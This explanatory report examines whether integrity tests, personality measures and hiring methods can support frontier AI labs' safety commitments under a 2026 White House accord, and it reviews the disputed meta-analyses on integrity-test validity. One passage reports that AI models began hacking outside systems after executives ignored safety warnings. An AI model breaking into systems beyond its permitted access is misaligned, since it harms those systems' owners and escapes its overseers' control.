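# Can Hiring for Integrity Support the Safety Commitments of Frontier AI Labs?

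## What safety commitments ask of staff, and how hiring methods are judged

Personnel selection is the set of methods an employer uses to decide whom to hire. Psychologists have studied these methods for about a century, and part of their work is on honesty, including whether an employer can tell before hiring someone if that person will steal, skip safety steps, falsify records or hide mistakes. That question now also applies to frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These labs have made safety commitments, which are public promises about how they will develop, test, secure or report on their models, and employees carry out or supervise the work behind every promise. A lab that vouches for its employees is offering their character as a reason to believe the promises, and an outsider may fairly ask how strong that reason is.

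### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to put four layers of control around their frontier models. Each layer depends on particular people carrying out specific tasks.

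The first layer is internal control. Staff monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and after release, including for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. They also make sure models do not break into outside systems. For this to work, engineers have to run the tests properly, read the alerts, and leave the monitoring on even when it slows them down.

The second layer is an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure someone fixes the faults. Its members have to tell colleagues, some of them senior, when a control has failed, and the engineers have to answer the team's questions truthfully. In the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check. Staff have to hand over complete records, including embarrassing ones, to an outsider who may not know what is missing.

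The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. Its job is to "oversee and receive reports from" the control teams and the auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes what they find, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Managers have to pass bad news upward without softening it, and directors have to act on it.

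A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced any way to enforce it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and told reporters that the models' complexity made it "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

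In December the companies and the administration added dates to the pledges. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists December 31 for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and January 31, 2027 for minimum internal standards. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment on boards is looser, since the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

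Some safety commitments are legally binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But a regulator can act on a breach only after learning of it, and lab staff are best placed to notice one. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken less than two weeks before the signing, in which 73% of American respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

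### Three kinds of human act

The accord and the labs' own safety policies depend on three kinds of acts: everyday diligence by many people, avoidance of harm by everyone with access, and reporting by at least one witness. These differ in how many people must behave well for a promise to hold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' published policies as they stood in December 2025 and includes examples of all three kinds.

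Testing mostly requires diligence. Seven of the twelve companies committed to bringing out a model's full abilities during evaluation, to avoid underestimating the danger. OpenAI, for instance, described testing a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the best supporting software available. This work is laborious, and if a tester gives up early, the model gets a low score that looks exactly like a harmless model's. Still, one person's brief carelessness seldom ruins an evaluation, because colleagues' work partly makes up for it. Since the commitment depends on the average conduct of many people, a hiring method that raises that average slightly does some good.

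Commitments that require staff to refrain from something are less forgiving, because one person can break them. Eleven of the twelve policies cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without the lab's safeguards. If one employee with access sells the weights, the commitment fails, however scrupulous everyone else was. It also fails if an engineer quietly disables a monitor that nobody else checks. Security specialists call this insider risk, the risk that someone with authorized access causes harm, by intent or carelessness. These commitments depend on the worst-behaved person with access, and raising the average integrity of staff may not improve that person's behavior.

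Reporting channels, by contrast, can work if only one witness is willing to use them. If five people see a manager sign off on a test that never took place, the lab finds out even if only one of them speaks. Anthropic promised its staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of its policy to the officer in charge of that policy, and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI said that any employee could raise concerns about violations and that it would track and investigate them.

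Someone also has to act on a safety warning. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without the appropriate security checks. If that account is right, the witnesses reported the problem and the people who received the warnings failed to act. Screening applicants for engineering jobs does not address failures by executives already in post.

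A similar gap affects promises to stop. Eight of the twelve policies include conditions for halting a model's development. To halt, the few people with authority over the work must decide not to continue, and they may be founders who were never interviewed for the job.

### What integrity means

Integrity means keeping rules and telling the truth when doing so has unwelcome consequences. Most people report a test result accurately when nothing is at stake, so honesty then is weak evidence of integrity. A lab needs an evaluator who will report a failed test in the week before a launch, knowing that the report will delay the release and annoy everyone on the team.

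Loyalty, an attachment to one's employer and colleagues, differs from integrity and sometimes conflicts with it. It can keep an engineer from selling model weights, but it can also keep them from reporting a friend who skipped an evaluation.

Agreeing with a lab's mission is also different from being willing to follow its safety rules. An employee may sincerely believe that the world will be safer if her lab builds the most powerful systems before its rivals do. That belief gives her a reason to work hard, but also a reason to treat a slow testing rule as an obstacle to the greater good. A colleague who thinks the mission is mistaken may still run every required test exactly as written. An interviewer who asks candidates how much they care about AI safety therefore learns more about their opinions than about whether they will keep a rule they find irritating.

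A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. Investigators check things such as criminal record, debts and foreign contacts to judge whether the person might leak secrets or give in to blackmail. These checks are relevant to the theft of model weights, but much less relevant to whether someone who keeps secrets would also sign a false test report.

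Employers try to detect integrity with three main tools. Integrity tests are questionnaires designed to predict theft, rule-breaking and other misconduct at work. Personality measures cover traits such as conscientiousness, the tendency to be dutiful, orderly, careful and persistent. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. Psychologists judge all three tools in the same way.

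### Criterion and validity coefficient

Researchers judge a hiring method by comparing people's scores with a later measure of their conduct, called the criterion. For honesty, the criterion is usually supervisors' ratings, records of theft or discipline, or employees' own anonymous admissions, and all of these are flawed. Supervisors see only a small part of what their staff do, disciplinary records include only people who were caught, and admissions depend on the candor of the people whose honesty is being measured. A frontier lab would want a criterion such as whether an engineer ran every required test and reported every failure, but an ordinary personnel file doesn't contain that information.

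The validity coefficient is the correlation between the score and the criterion. Psychologists write it *r*. To calculate it, a researcher expresses each person's score as a distance from the group's average, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), does the same for each person's conduct, multiplies the two numbers for each person, and averages the products:

r = (1/n) Σ z(score) × z(conduct)

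An *r* of 0 means the scores do not predict conduct, and an *r* of 1 means they predict it perfectly. People who score one standard deviation above average behave, on average, *r* standard deviations better than average. With *r* = .15, that difference is very small, and people with identical scores differ in conduct almost as much as the whole group does.

To see what such numbers mean in practice, suppose a company hired 200 people without looking at their integrity scores. A researcher later splits them into the 100 with the higher scores and the 100 with the lower scores, then ranks all 200 by conduct.

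| Validity (r) | High scorers who land in the better-behaved half (out of 100) | High scorers among the 20 worst offenders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 |
| .15 | 55 | 8 |
| .40 | 63 | 4 or 5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

These figures assume that scores and conduct both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship. At a correlation of .15, a high score predicts conduct slightly better than a coin toss. At .40 the advantage is clear, and a company that hires thousands of people would notice it in its losses, but four or five of the 20 worst offenders still come from the half with the better scores. The first column of results is the relevant one for diligence, and the second is the relevant one for abstaining.

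Most employees never steal anything and a few steal a lot. Misconduct like this does not follow a bell curve, which limits how high the coefficient can go. If one hire in a hundred steals, even a test that ranked every thief at the very bottom would correlate with theft at only about .27. The coefficient therefore depends on the base rate, the share of people who would commit the offense without any screening, as well as on the quality of the test. A test that correlates at .15 with a rare offense may be better than one that correlates at .15 with something common, like lateness.

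### Who takes the test

In a predictive study, researchers test applicants, withhold the results from hiring managers, and compare the scores with the new employees' conduct a year or two later. In a concurrent study, they test current employees and compare the scores with conduct already on record. Concurrent studies are quicker and cheaper, but their results can be badly misleading.

Current employees have much less reason than applicants to polish their answers, and some of the worst offenders will have quit or lost their jobs before the study begins. When the same employees take the test and report their own misconduct, frank people admit to more on both forms and guarded people to less. This produces a correlation even if the test could not have identified likely offenders among applicants. For a lab that wants to screen applicants, a predictive study is much better evidence than a study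 of current employees.

Chance also makes single studies imprecise. If a study of 200 hires finds *r* = .15, the data fit true values from about .01 to about .28. Researchers therefore pool many studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary that gives larger studies more weight.

### Corrections and range restriction

Researchers often correct the coefficients they publish, and the same data can yield very different numbers depending on which corrections they make. Suppose a company gives its applicants an integrity test and hires the better-scoring half. Among those hired, test scores correlate at .15 with a supervisor's rating of their honesty.

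One correction deals with the unreliability of the rating. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree. If their ratings correlate at only .50, that number is the reliability of a single supervisor's rating, and the standard correction divides the observed coefficient by its square root:

.15 / √.50 = .21

The result estimates how well the test would predict the conduct itself, without the random error in supervisors' ratings. This is a reasonable aim, since the public cares about what engineers do rather than how their managers rate them. Researchers estimating a test's practical value do not also correct for the test's own unreliability, because an employer has to use the test as it is.

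The other correction deals with range restriction, the shrinking of a correlation when researchers can study only the people who passed selection. In the example, everyone hired scored in the upper half, so their scores vary less than those of all applicants. This smaller variation weakens the correlation between scores and conduct. The upper half of a bell curve has only about 60% of the spread of the whole, so a test with a validity of .40 among all applicants would show about .25 among the people hired.

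To undo this, researchers need *u*, the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among hires. The correction is

r(corrected) = u·r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

In the example, *u* is about 1.66, and the .21 becomes .34. The same data have now produced .15, .21 and .34, and any of these could be published as the test's validity. When a lab or test publisher cites a coefficient, readers need to know which one it is.

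The correction for range restriction is right only if *u* is right. Many studies never recorded the spread of scores among applicants, so readers have to estimate it or take it from elsewhere. If the company in the example had actually picked its staff by their degrees and references, the hires' scores would have varied about as much as the applicants' did. The correct figure would then be .21, and the whole increase to .34 would be an error.

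The correction for unreliability does not fix rating errors that favor dishonest people, because it assumes that supervisors' errors are random and unrelated to honesty. An engineer who falsifies a test and hides it well, for example, gets a good rating because of the dishonesty.

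## Integrity tests and the dispute over how well they predict misconduct

Two large meta-analyses of integrity tests disagree on how well the tests predict job performance. The first, published in 1993, estimated a correlation of .41, and the second, published in 2012, estimated .15. Both appeared in respected journals, so a lab or a test publisher could cite either figure. Their estimates for misconduct are also far apart and depend heavily on who reported the misconduct.

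### Overt and personality-based tests

Applicants can see what an overt integrity test is for. They answer questions about their attitudes to dishonesty, such as whether taking small items home from work is stealing, how easy it is to get away with theft, and what share of the people they know would never steal. The reasoning is that people who steal tend to think theft is common and excusable. Many overt tests also include questions about the applicant's own past. QIC-WD's *Integrity Tests* (2020), written by Michael Cunningham and Megan Paul for US child-welfare agencies, gives the example of an item on which candidates fill in the dollar value of the supplies they take home each month beyond what the job requires. The Reid Report, which dates from 1951, and the Stanton Survey are well-known overt tests.

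Personality-based integrity tests have few or no questions about theft. Applicants may have to say how often they blush, whether they make their bed, or whether they are more sensible than adventurous. Publishers score the answers for traits such as dependability and conscientiousness, and aim to predict absence, disciplinary trouble and drug use as well as theft. These tests overlap so much with ordinary personality questionnaires that one publisher saw no fundamental difference between them.

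On questions about past acts, an applicant who truthfully admits to an old theft scores worse than a thief who denies everything. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technical questions, described this as a logical conundrum in *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990). Applicants can also slant their answers to attitude questions, on either kind of test.

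Either the employer or the publisher scores the answers. When OTA looked at the market, most publishers that did their own scoring reported a verdict, such as "recommend" or "not acceptable", because buyers without training in psychology found verdicts easier to use than scores. They kept their scoring keys secret, which made independent research difficult. The cut-off between passing and failing varied with the test and the employer, and between 30 and 60 percent of test-takers fell below it. A supermarket with many applicants can turn that many people away. A frontier lab competing for scarce researchers probably can't, and a cut-off low enough to keep most of them would screen out very few people.

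### The 1988 polygraph law

Written honesty tests existed as early as the 1920s, but American employers who wanted to check applicants' honesty long preferred the polygraph. According to the legal information site FindLaw, examiners gave about four million polygraph tests a year, 70 to 80 percent of them to screen job applicants. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which took effect on December 27, 1988, ended most of this testing. According to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008), a private employer may not require or suggest that an applicant take a lie detector test, and may not use the results of one. Some security firms and drug companies have limited exemptions, as do employers investigating a specific loss. None of these exemptions covers an AI lab's ordinary hiring, although the federal government may test employees of contractors who do intelligence work.

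The act defines a lie detector as a mechanical or electrical device for judging whether someone is honest. That definition excludes paper questionnaires, so employers switched to them. FindLaw reports that by 1990 some 6,000 organizations were administering up to five million integrity tests a year. OTA found that employers mainly used them to fill less-skilled jobs, such as store clerk. A few states set their own limits on the tests. Rhode Island, for instance, does not let an employer make an integrity test the "primary basis" of a decision.

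Before the polygraph ban, researchers often validated a questionnaire by checking whether people who did badly on it also did badly on a polygraph. OTA cited 14 such studies, with correlations from .29 to .86. But nobody had shown that polygraphs were accurate enough for hiring, so even a high correlation did not show that a questionnaire was. Applicants who knew a polygraph might follow may also have confessed on the questionnaire because they expected to fail the polygraph anyway.

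### Thefts that employers caught

A more direct approach is to test applicants, hire all of them, and see who steals. OTA found five studies of overt tests that roughly followed this design, two in the grocery industry, two in department stores and one in a convenience store chain. Each test's publisher also ran the study. The correlations in the last column are calculated from the counts OTA reported.

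| Employees tested and hired | Caught, among those who failed the test | Caught, among those who passed | Correlation between failing and getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 479 | 6.7% | 0.4% | .17 |
| 3,790 | 3.4% | 1.0% | .08 |
| 527 | 7.9% | 2.9% | .10 |
| 61 | 27.3% | 6.0% | .27 |
| 801 | 3.3% | 2.1% | .04 |

In all five studies, employers caught a larger share of the people who failed the test than of those who passed. In the largest study, of 3,790 employees, the rate was more than three times as high, but the correlation was only .08 because employers caught so few people overall. A test publisher could cite the ratio and a critic the correlation from the same data. Most of those who failed never appeared in a theft record.

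The records were also poor measures of theft. One employer counted staff it had disciplined for mishandling cash, some of whom may only have been careless. Researchers studying volunteer bell ringers for the Salvation Army treated smaller collections as a sign of stealing, although some volunteers may have stood where people gave less. OTA concluded that the research neither clearly supported nor dismissed the claim that the tests predict dishonesty. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1991), in *Integrity Testing*, replied that the report could mislead businesses and legislators, and that testing experts had called it scientifically flawed. John Jones worked for the test publisher London House, and William Harris for the Stanton Corporation, which published the Stanton Survey.

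### The 1993 meta-analysis

Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt had no ties to test publishers, and they began their research as skeptics. Their *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993) pooled 665 validity coefficients, 389 for overt tests and 276 for personality-based ones, across 576,460 data points. A longer version, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), written for a US defense research center on personnel security, describes their methods. They contacted the publishers of all 43 integrity tests that an earlier review had found in use in the United States, and of some that the review had missed. Only 247 of the coefficients came from published studies or reviews. Most of the others came from publishers' technical reports, and some came from computer printouts that nobody had written up.

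The best-known result from Ones and colleagues is a correlation of .41 between integrity test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. It comes from 23 coefficients covering 6,674 people who took the test as applicants and whose supervisors rated them later. The average raw correlation was .25. Ones and colleagues took the reliability of a supervisor's rating to be .52, and dividing by its square root gives .35. They also estimated that scores among the people studied had 81 percent of the spread found among applicants, and correcting for this range restriction raises the figure to about .41. Chance and the other distortions they corrected for accounted for all the variation among the 23 results, so they treated .41 as the same in every workplace.

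The results for misconduct varied far more. Psychologists call deliberate acts that harm an employer or colleagues counterproductive work behavior, which ranges from absence and theft to sabotage. The corrected correlation averaged .47 overall, .58 in studies that relied on people's own admissions, and .32 in studies that used outside evidence, such as disciplinary records or supervisors' reports. Concurrent studies averaged .56 and predictive studies .36.

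Since these features tend to occur together, Ones and colleagues sorted the coefficients by five of them at once: the type of test, self-reported or outside evidence, theft or broad misconduct, predictive or concurrent design, and applicants or current employees. An employer needs the result for applicants, with outside evidence of what they did later. For broad misconduct, the estimate was .39 for overt tests and .29 for personality-based tests, with the second figure based on 62 studies of 76,835 applicants. For theft alone, it was only .13 for overt tests, and there were no such studies of personality-based tests. Unreliable theft records could have lowered that figure, but Ones and colleagues calculated that even if the records' reliability was as low as .30, the estimate would rise only to .20.

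A frontier lab would have reason to care more about the .13 for theft than the .39 for broad misconduct. Broad misconduct includes lateness, absence and disciplinary trouble, which resemble the everyday lapses that weaken a testing program. Selling model weights or falsifying a test record is closer to theft because it is rare, deliberate and hidden.

Some of the other results are reason for caution about the corrections. Among current employees, the corrected correlation between overt tests and admissions of broad misconduct was .99. No test can correlate with conduct more strongly than the square root of its own reliability, a limit that averaged .91 for overt tests. Either the corrections went too far, or the same answering habits affected both the test and the admissions. Ones and colleagues thought studies of current employees overestimated the correlation and relied on the studies of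 applicants.

### The 2012 meta-analysis

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) worried that earlier conclusions leaned too heavily on test publishers' unpublished data. For *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, they kept only studies that met professional standards for validating tests and that related scores on integrity scales to individuals' conduct. That left 104 studies, written by test publishers and other researchers in similar proportions.

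Their figures were much lower than those of 1993. Integrity tests correlated .12 with job performance, .26 with counterproductive work behavior and only .07 with turnover. Correcting for unreliability in the outcome measures raised these correlations to .15, .32 and .09. Few studies had recorded enough data to correct for range restriction, but an illustrative correction raised the figure for job performance only from .15 to .18.

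| Corrected correlation with | Ones and colleagues, all studies | Van Iddekinge and colleagues, all studies |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .34 | .15 |
| Misconduct, all evidence | .47 | .32 |
| Misconduct, self-reported | .58 | .42 |
| Misconduct, other evidence | .32 | .11 (others' reports), .15 (employee records) |

The figure .32 appears in both columns, but Ones and colleagues obtained it by excluding self-reports, and Van Iddekinge and colleagues by including them. Without self-reports, the newer estimates are less than half the older ones.

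Van Iddekinge and colleagues also compared studies by who wrote them. For job performance, the corrected correlation was .27 in studies by test publishers and .12 in all others. Ones and colleagues had found almost no difference between published and unpublished studies, but that comparison doesn't separate studies by author, since test publishers' employees also write journal articles. John Jones of the test publisher London House wrote or co-wrote more than thirty of the studies coded for the Ones meta-analysis.

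### The exchange in the journal

The *Journal of Applied Psychology* published the 2012 meta-analysis with two critical comments, a reply, and an assessment by two other psychologists. In the first comment, *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012), Harris, Jones and four colleagues welcomed the finding that the tests are meaningfully related to misconduct but disputed much of the rest. They questioned the coding of some statistics and the corrections for unreliable criteria. They objected that Van Iddekinge and colleagues had left out several kinds of study, including those that compare groups known to differ in honesty and those that track a company's losses over time.

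OTA had already examined both of these kinds of study, and neither is strong evidence about hiring. In the group comparisons, convicted felons scored much worse than job applicants, by as much as two standard deviations. The tests therefore detect some difference between the groups, but felons may differ from ordinary applicants in many ways unrelated to small thefts at work. The studies of company losses mostly lacked control groups. In one, losses fell most in the first two months after the company introduced the test, when nearly all of its staff had been hired before the test. The one study with two control groups found no statistically significant difference in losses between the stores. Leaving out such studies therefore looks defensible.

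In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012) argued that the newer meta-analysis covered only part of the available data and included some scales that were not integrity tests, which could have lowered its average. They also criticized how it handled range restriction and its failure to sort the studies by several features at once. The last criticism has some merit, because the corrected figures of .11 and .15 combine studies of applicants with studies of current employees, and sorting had made a large difference in the 1993 analysis.

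They also argued that the gap between publishers' results and other researchers' does not prove bias, since other explanations are possible, even likely. Publishers might, for example, have better access to real applicants. But the cause of the gap matters less to a lab's auditor than to the publishers. Whether the publishers' higher figure comes from bias or from unusually favorable conditions, an outsider shouldn't assume that it will hold at a company that buys the test and uses it in its own way.

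In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied that the disputed choices would have had little or no effect on their results. Of the studies from the 1993 meta-analysis that they could obtain, only about 30 percent met their standards. Some kinds of excluded studies gave suspiciously high figures, with corrected correlations of up to .80 in studies that used polygraphs. They also reported having difficulty getting studies and other information from the researchers who wrote the two comments.

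*On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity* (Sackett and Schmitt, 2012) compared the two meta-analyses on equal terms, using only predictive studies of applicants with a criterion other than self-report. The results still differed. Sackett and Schmitt thought it unlikely that the cause was the rules for excluding studies, the corrections, or chance differences in which studies each team had. Their view of the corrections is supported, at least for job performance, by a gap in the uncorrected correlations. Those pooled by Ones and colleagues averaged about .19 in predictive studies and .22 in concurrent ones, compared with .12 in the newer meta-analysis. Neither team had published every coefficient it used, so Sackett and Schmitt could not find out where the difference came from.

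Both meta-analyses found positive correlations between test scores and misconduct, even when someone other than the test-taker reported it, and nobody in the exchange claimed that the tests are useless. The size of the correlations remains unsettled. One team estimated .29 to .39 for applicants, while the other's overall figures were much lower. Both teams also found much higher correlations when employees reported their own misconduct.

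### Self-reports and records

The .42 correlation with misconduct that a lab might truthfully cite for its integrity test comes from studies in which test-takers reported their own misconduct. When the evidence came from supervisors, colleagues or files, the correlation fell to between .11 and .15. That is about the difference between the .40 and .15 rows in the earlier illustration with 200 hires.

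The gap has two explanations with opposite implications. The publishers argue that employers never learn about most misconduct. Suppose that 20 percent of employees steal and the company catches one in ten of them at random, so that 2 percent have a theft on record. A test that correlates at .42 with actual stealing would then correlate at only .12 with the records. Undetected theft could therefore explain the whole gap, in which case the self-reports would be closer to the truth.

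The other explanation is frankness, which can also distort concurrent studies. If the test and the admissions each correlated at .65 with frankness, they would correlate with each other at .42 even if the test had no connection to anyone's conduct. Such a test would not predict recorded misconduct, so the small correlations with records suggest that the tests do measure something beyond frankness. But those correlations are compatible with tests much weaker than .42 suggests.

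The evidence on admissions as a measure of misconduct is mixed. Ones and colleagues noted that in research on juvenile delinquency, admissions correlate at about .50 with actual behavior, so they carry some information about it. But the correlation between overt tests and admissions of broad misconduct was .99 among current employees and only .46 among applicants, most likely, in their view, because applicants are less willing to admit to things. If so, these correlations partly reflect people's willingness to admit misconduct. Every study in their database that used admissions was also concurrent, so none showed that a test could predict what a new hire would later admit to.

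The lower estimates of how well integrity tests predict misconduct are the better guide for an outsider judging a safety commitment. An employee who would falsify a result and then deny it is the greatest threat to a commitment to report safety test results honestly. In a study that relies on self-reports, this person counts as a well-behaved employee with a good integrity score, which makes the integrity test look more accurate.

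Records also miss some thefts, and the calculation with 20 percent of employees stealing assumed that the company catches thieves at random. OTA pointed out that if the people who score well on the test are also the best at avoiding detection, the correlation with detected theft could be higher than the true one, so it isn't a guaranteed minimum. For example, an engineer who can guess the right answers on a questionnaire may also know which logs nobody reads.

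### Evidence on technical staff

Most of the research comes from jobs that have little in common with work at a frontier lab. Of the 665 coefficients from 1993, 503 came from service industries, especially retail. The outcomes included cash shortages, absence, lateness, drug use and dismissal. In one study that OTA described, a hotel business hired all 169 applicants who took an integrity test. About 70 percent of those who failed later lost their jobs, compared with 42 percent of those who passed, but the reasons for the terminations were unclear.

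Ones and colleagues found that integrity tests predicted misconduct better in highly complex jobs than in simpler ones. The corrected correlation was .68 for highly complex jobs, .40 for moderately complex ones and .43 for simple ones. They had expected the tests to work less well in complex jobs, because able applicants might disguise themselves better and their dishonesty might be harder to detect. They suggested that the result may arise because people in complex jobs work with less supervision and have more opportunity to misbehave, but called this purely speculative.

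The .68 figure is based on 21 coefficients from 2,246 people, and the analysis combined self-reports with other evidence. It also left out 300 of the 443 coefficients for misconduct because the studies had not described the jobs clearly enough. For job performance, only 11 coefficients, covering 754 people, came from highly complex jobs. Some of the studies in the database involved police officers, psychiatric counselors, and radiation-protection and chemical technicians. Their work is probably more like work at an AI lab than supermarket work is, but it still differs from machine learning research.

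Summaries of the work tend to leave out the small sample. The QIC-WD summary, for example, tells employers that the tests' value extends to professionals and upper management, and cites the 1993 meta-analysis as its source. It cites the 2012 meta-analysis only on turnover and omits that study's lower estimates for job performance and misconduct. The summary's first author, Cunningham, had also signed the test publishers' comment.

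Recent research has not settled how well integrity tests predict misconduct among technical staff. Paul Sackett and others have since argued that many earlier meta-analyses corrected wrongly for range restriction (recounted in Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*), so the older high figures deserve extra caution. In *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors*, Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues (2026) compared personality characteristics as predictors of misconduct using relative weight analysis, a method for dividing predictive power among overlapping traits. Three of the four authors work for Hogan Assessment Systems, whose founder developed one of the personality-based integrity tests in the 1993 database. Knowing which traits best predict misconduct would not tell a lab whether a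 test given to applicants for research jobs predicts how they behave once hired.

A lab could run its own predictive study by withholding test scores from hiring managers and supervisors, then comparing the scores with independent checks of the new employees' work. Few of the studies that OTA reviewed made clear whether the people rating employees had seen their test scores. If the true correlation is .15, the lab would need about 350 hires to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and more if the misconduct is rare.

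## Conscientiousness and Honesty-Humility as predictors of keeping rules

A lab could measure much of what commercial integrity tests cover by assessing the underlying personality traits directly, with questionnaires that psychologists have used in hundreds of studies. The most relevant traits are conscientiousness and Honesty-Humility, which overlap very little and seem to matter for different kinds of safety commitment.

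### The traits and their facets

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and anger). Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee developed the six-trait HEXACO model. They argued that, in several languages, the words people use to describe one another fall more naturally into six groups. The added trait is Honesty-Humility, the tendency to be sincere, fair and unwilling to exploit others.

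Each HEXACO trait has four narrower parts, or facets. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) defines the facets of Honesty-Humility as Sincerity (being genuine with people), Fairness (avoiding fraud and corruption), Greed Avoidance (having little interest in luxury and status) and Modesty. One Fairness item asks whether the respondent would steal a million dollars if certain of never getting caught. The facets of Conscientiousness are Organization, Diligence (working hard), Perfectionism (attention to detail) and Prudence (thinking before acting).

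Overt integrity tests cover much the same ground as Fairness, and personality-based ones are closer to conscientiousness.

*Big Five vs. HEXACO* (Stehlík, 2025) cites a review of research on personality and work in which Conscientiousness and Honesty-Humility correlate at only .20. Of 100 people from the more conscientious half of a population, about 56 will also be in the higher-scoring half for Honesty-Humility, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated. An engineer who keeps careful lab notes is therefore only a little more likely than a disorganized colleague to be scrupulously honest.

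Employers have little commercial reason to notice the difference. In the same figures, conscientiousness correlates at .24 with how well people do their main tasks, and Honesty-Humility at only .06. A lab that judged its hiring methods by employees' technical output would conclude that Honesty-Humility was not worth measuring.

### Misconduct at work

*Interpersonal deviance, organizational deviance, and their common correlates* (Berry, Ones and Sackett, 2007) pooled studies of two kinds of misconduct. Interpersonal deviance, such as bullying, harms colleagues, and organizational deviance, such as theft, sabotage or lateness, harms the employer. The two correlated at .62, so people who do one often do the other. Among personality traits, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability had the strongest links with good behavior, while demographic characteristics had almost no link.

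That analysis used the Big Five, which has no separate honesty trait. *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (Pletzer, Bentvelzen and colleagues, 2019) compared the Big Five with HEXACO and found that Honesty-Humility had the strongest relationship with misconduct of any trait. The Big Five together explained about 19 percent of the variance in misconduct, and the HEXACO traits explained about 32 percent. Taking square roots gives correlations of about .44 and .57 for the best combination of traits in each model.

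A later review, *Personality and job performance* (Pletzer and Abrahams, 2025), also found that HEXACO explained more variance than the Big Five, but both figures were lower, at 20.1 percent and 14.9 percent, as Stehlík reports them. The drop is probably due in part to corrections for unreliable measurement, which raised the 2019 correlations. Honesty-Humility and conscientiousness alone explain about 19 percent, nearly all of HEXACO's total, as calculated from the review's correlations.

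Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues (2020) pooled 29 studies in *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model* to see which personality facets correlate with misbehavior. A negative correlation means that people who score higher on a facet misbehave less.

| Trait or facet | Observed correlation with misconduct | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **Honesty-Humility** | −.35 | −.42 |
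| Fairness | −.42 | −.52 |
| Sincerity | −.28 | −.36 |
| Modesty | −.23 | −.30 |
| Greed Avoidance | −.21 | −.25 |
| **Conscientiousness** | −.33 | −.39 |
| Prudence | −.29 | −.38 |
| Diligence | −.28 | −.36 |
| Organization | −.25 | −.31 |
| Perfectionism | −.16 | −.22 |

The observed figures are the better guide for an employer, because the corrected ones also adjust for the questionnaire's unreliability. Even so, the observed figures are probably too high for hiring. The studies mostly measured misconduct by asking employees how often they had committed it, so they share the weakness of integrity-test research that relies on admissions.

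Pletzer and colleagues found that the correlations for Honesty-Humility, and for Fairness in particular, were weaker when researchers measured personality and misconduct at different times. Only one of the 29 studies is labeled as an applicant sample, and it had 260 people.

Nine of the studies, with 2,570 participants, had measured every facet. In these studies, the six broad traits together explained 24.4 percent of the variance in misconduct. Fairness alone explained 18.7 percent, and Fairness, Diligence and Prudence together explained 26 percent. Pletzer and colleagues picked those three facets using the same data, which inflates that last figure a little, but the result suggests that a short questionnaire on the right facets could predict misconduct as well as a long one.

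The largest synthesis of this kind is *Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026), from the University of Minnesota. It combines 46 articles that cover 62 kinds of harmful behavior or closely related variables, at work and elsewhere, from more than 1,200 studies and 850,000 people. The analysis separates the overall level of a person's scores from their pattern, meaning which traits are high relative to the others. Two applicants could have the same average score, for example, with one high on extraversion and low on agreeableness and the other the reverse. The pattern was much more predictive than the overall level, and different forms of misconduct went with different patterns. Adding an applicant's scores into a single total would therefore discard most of the useful information. The synthesis used the Big Five, so it does not include Honesty-Humility.

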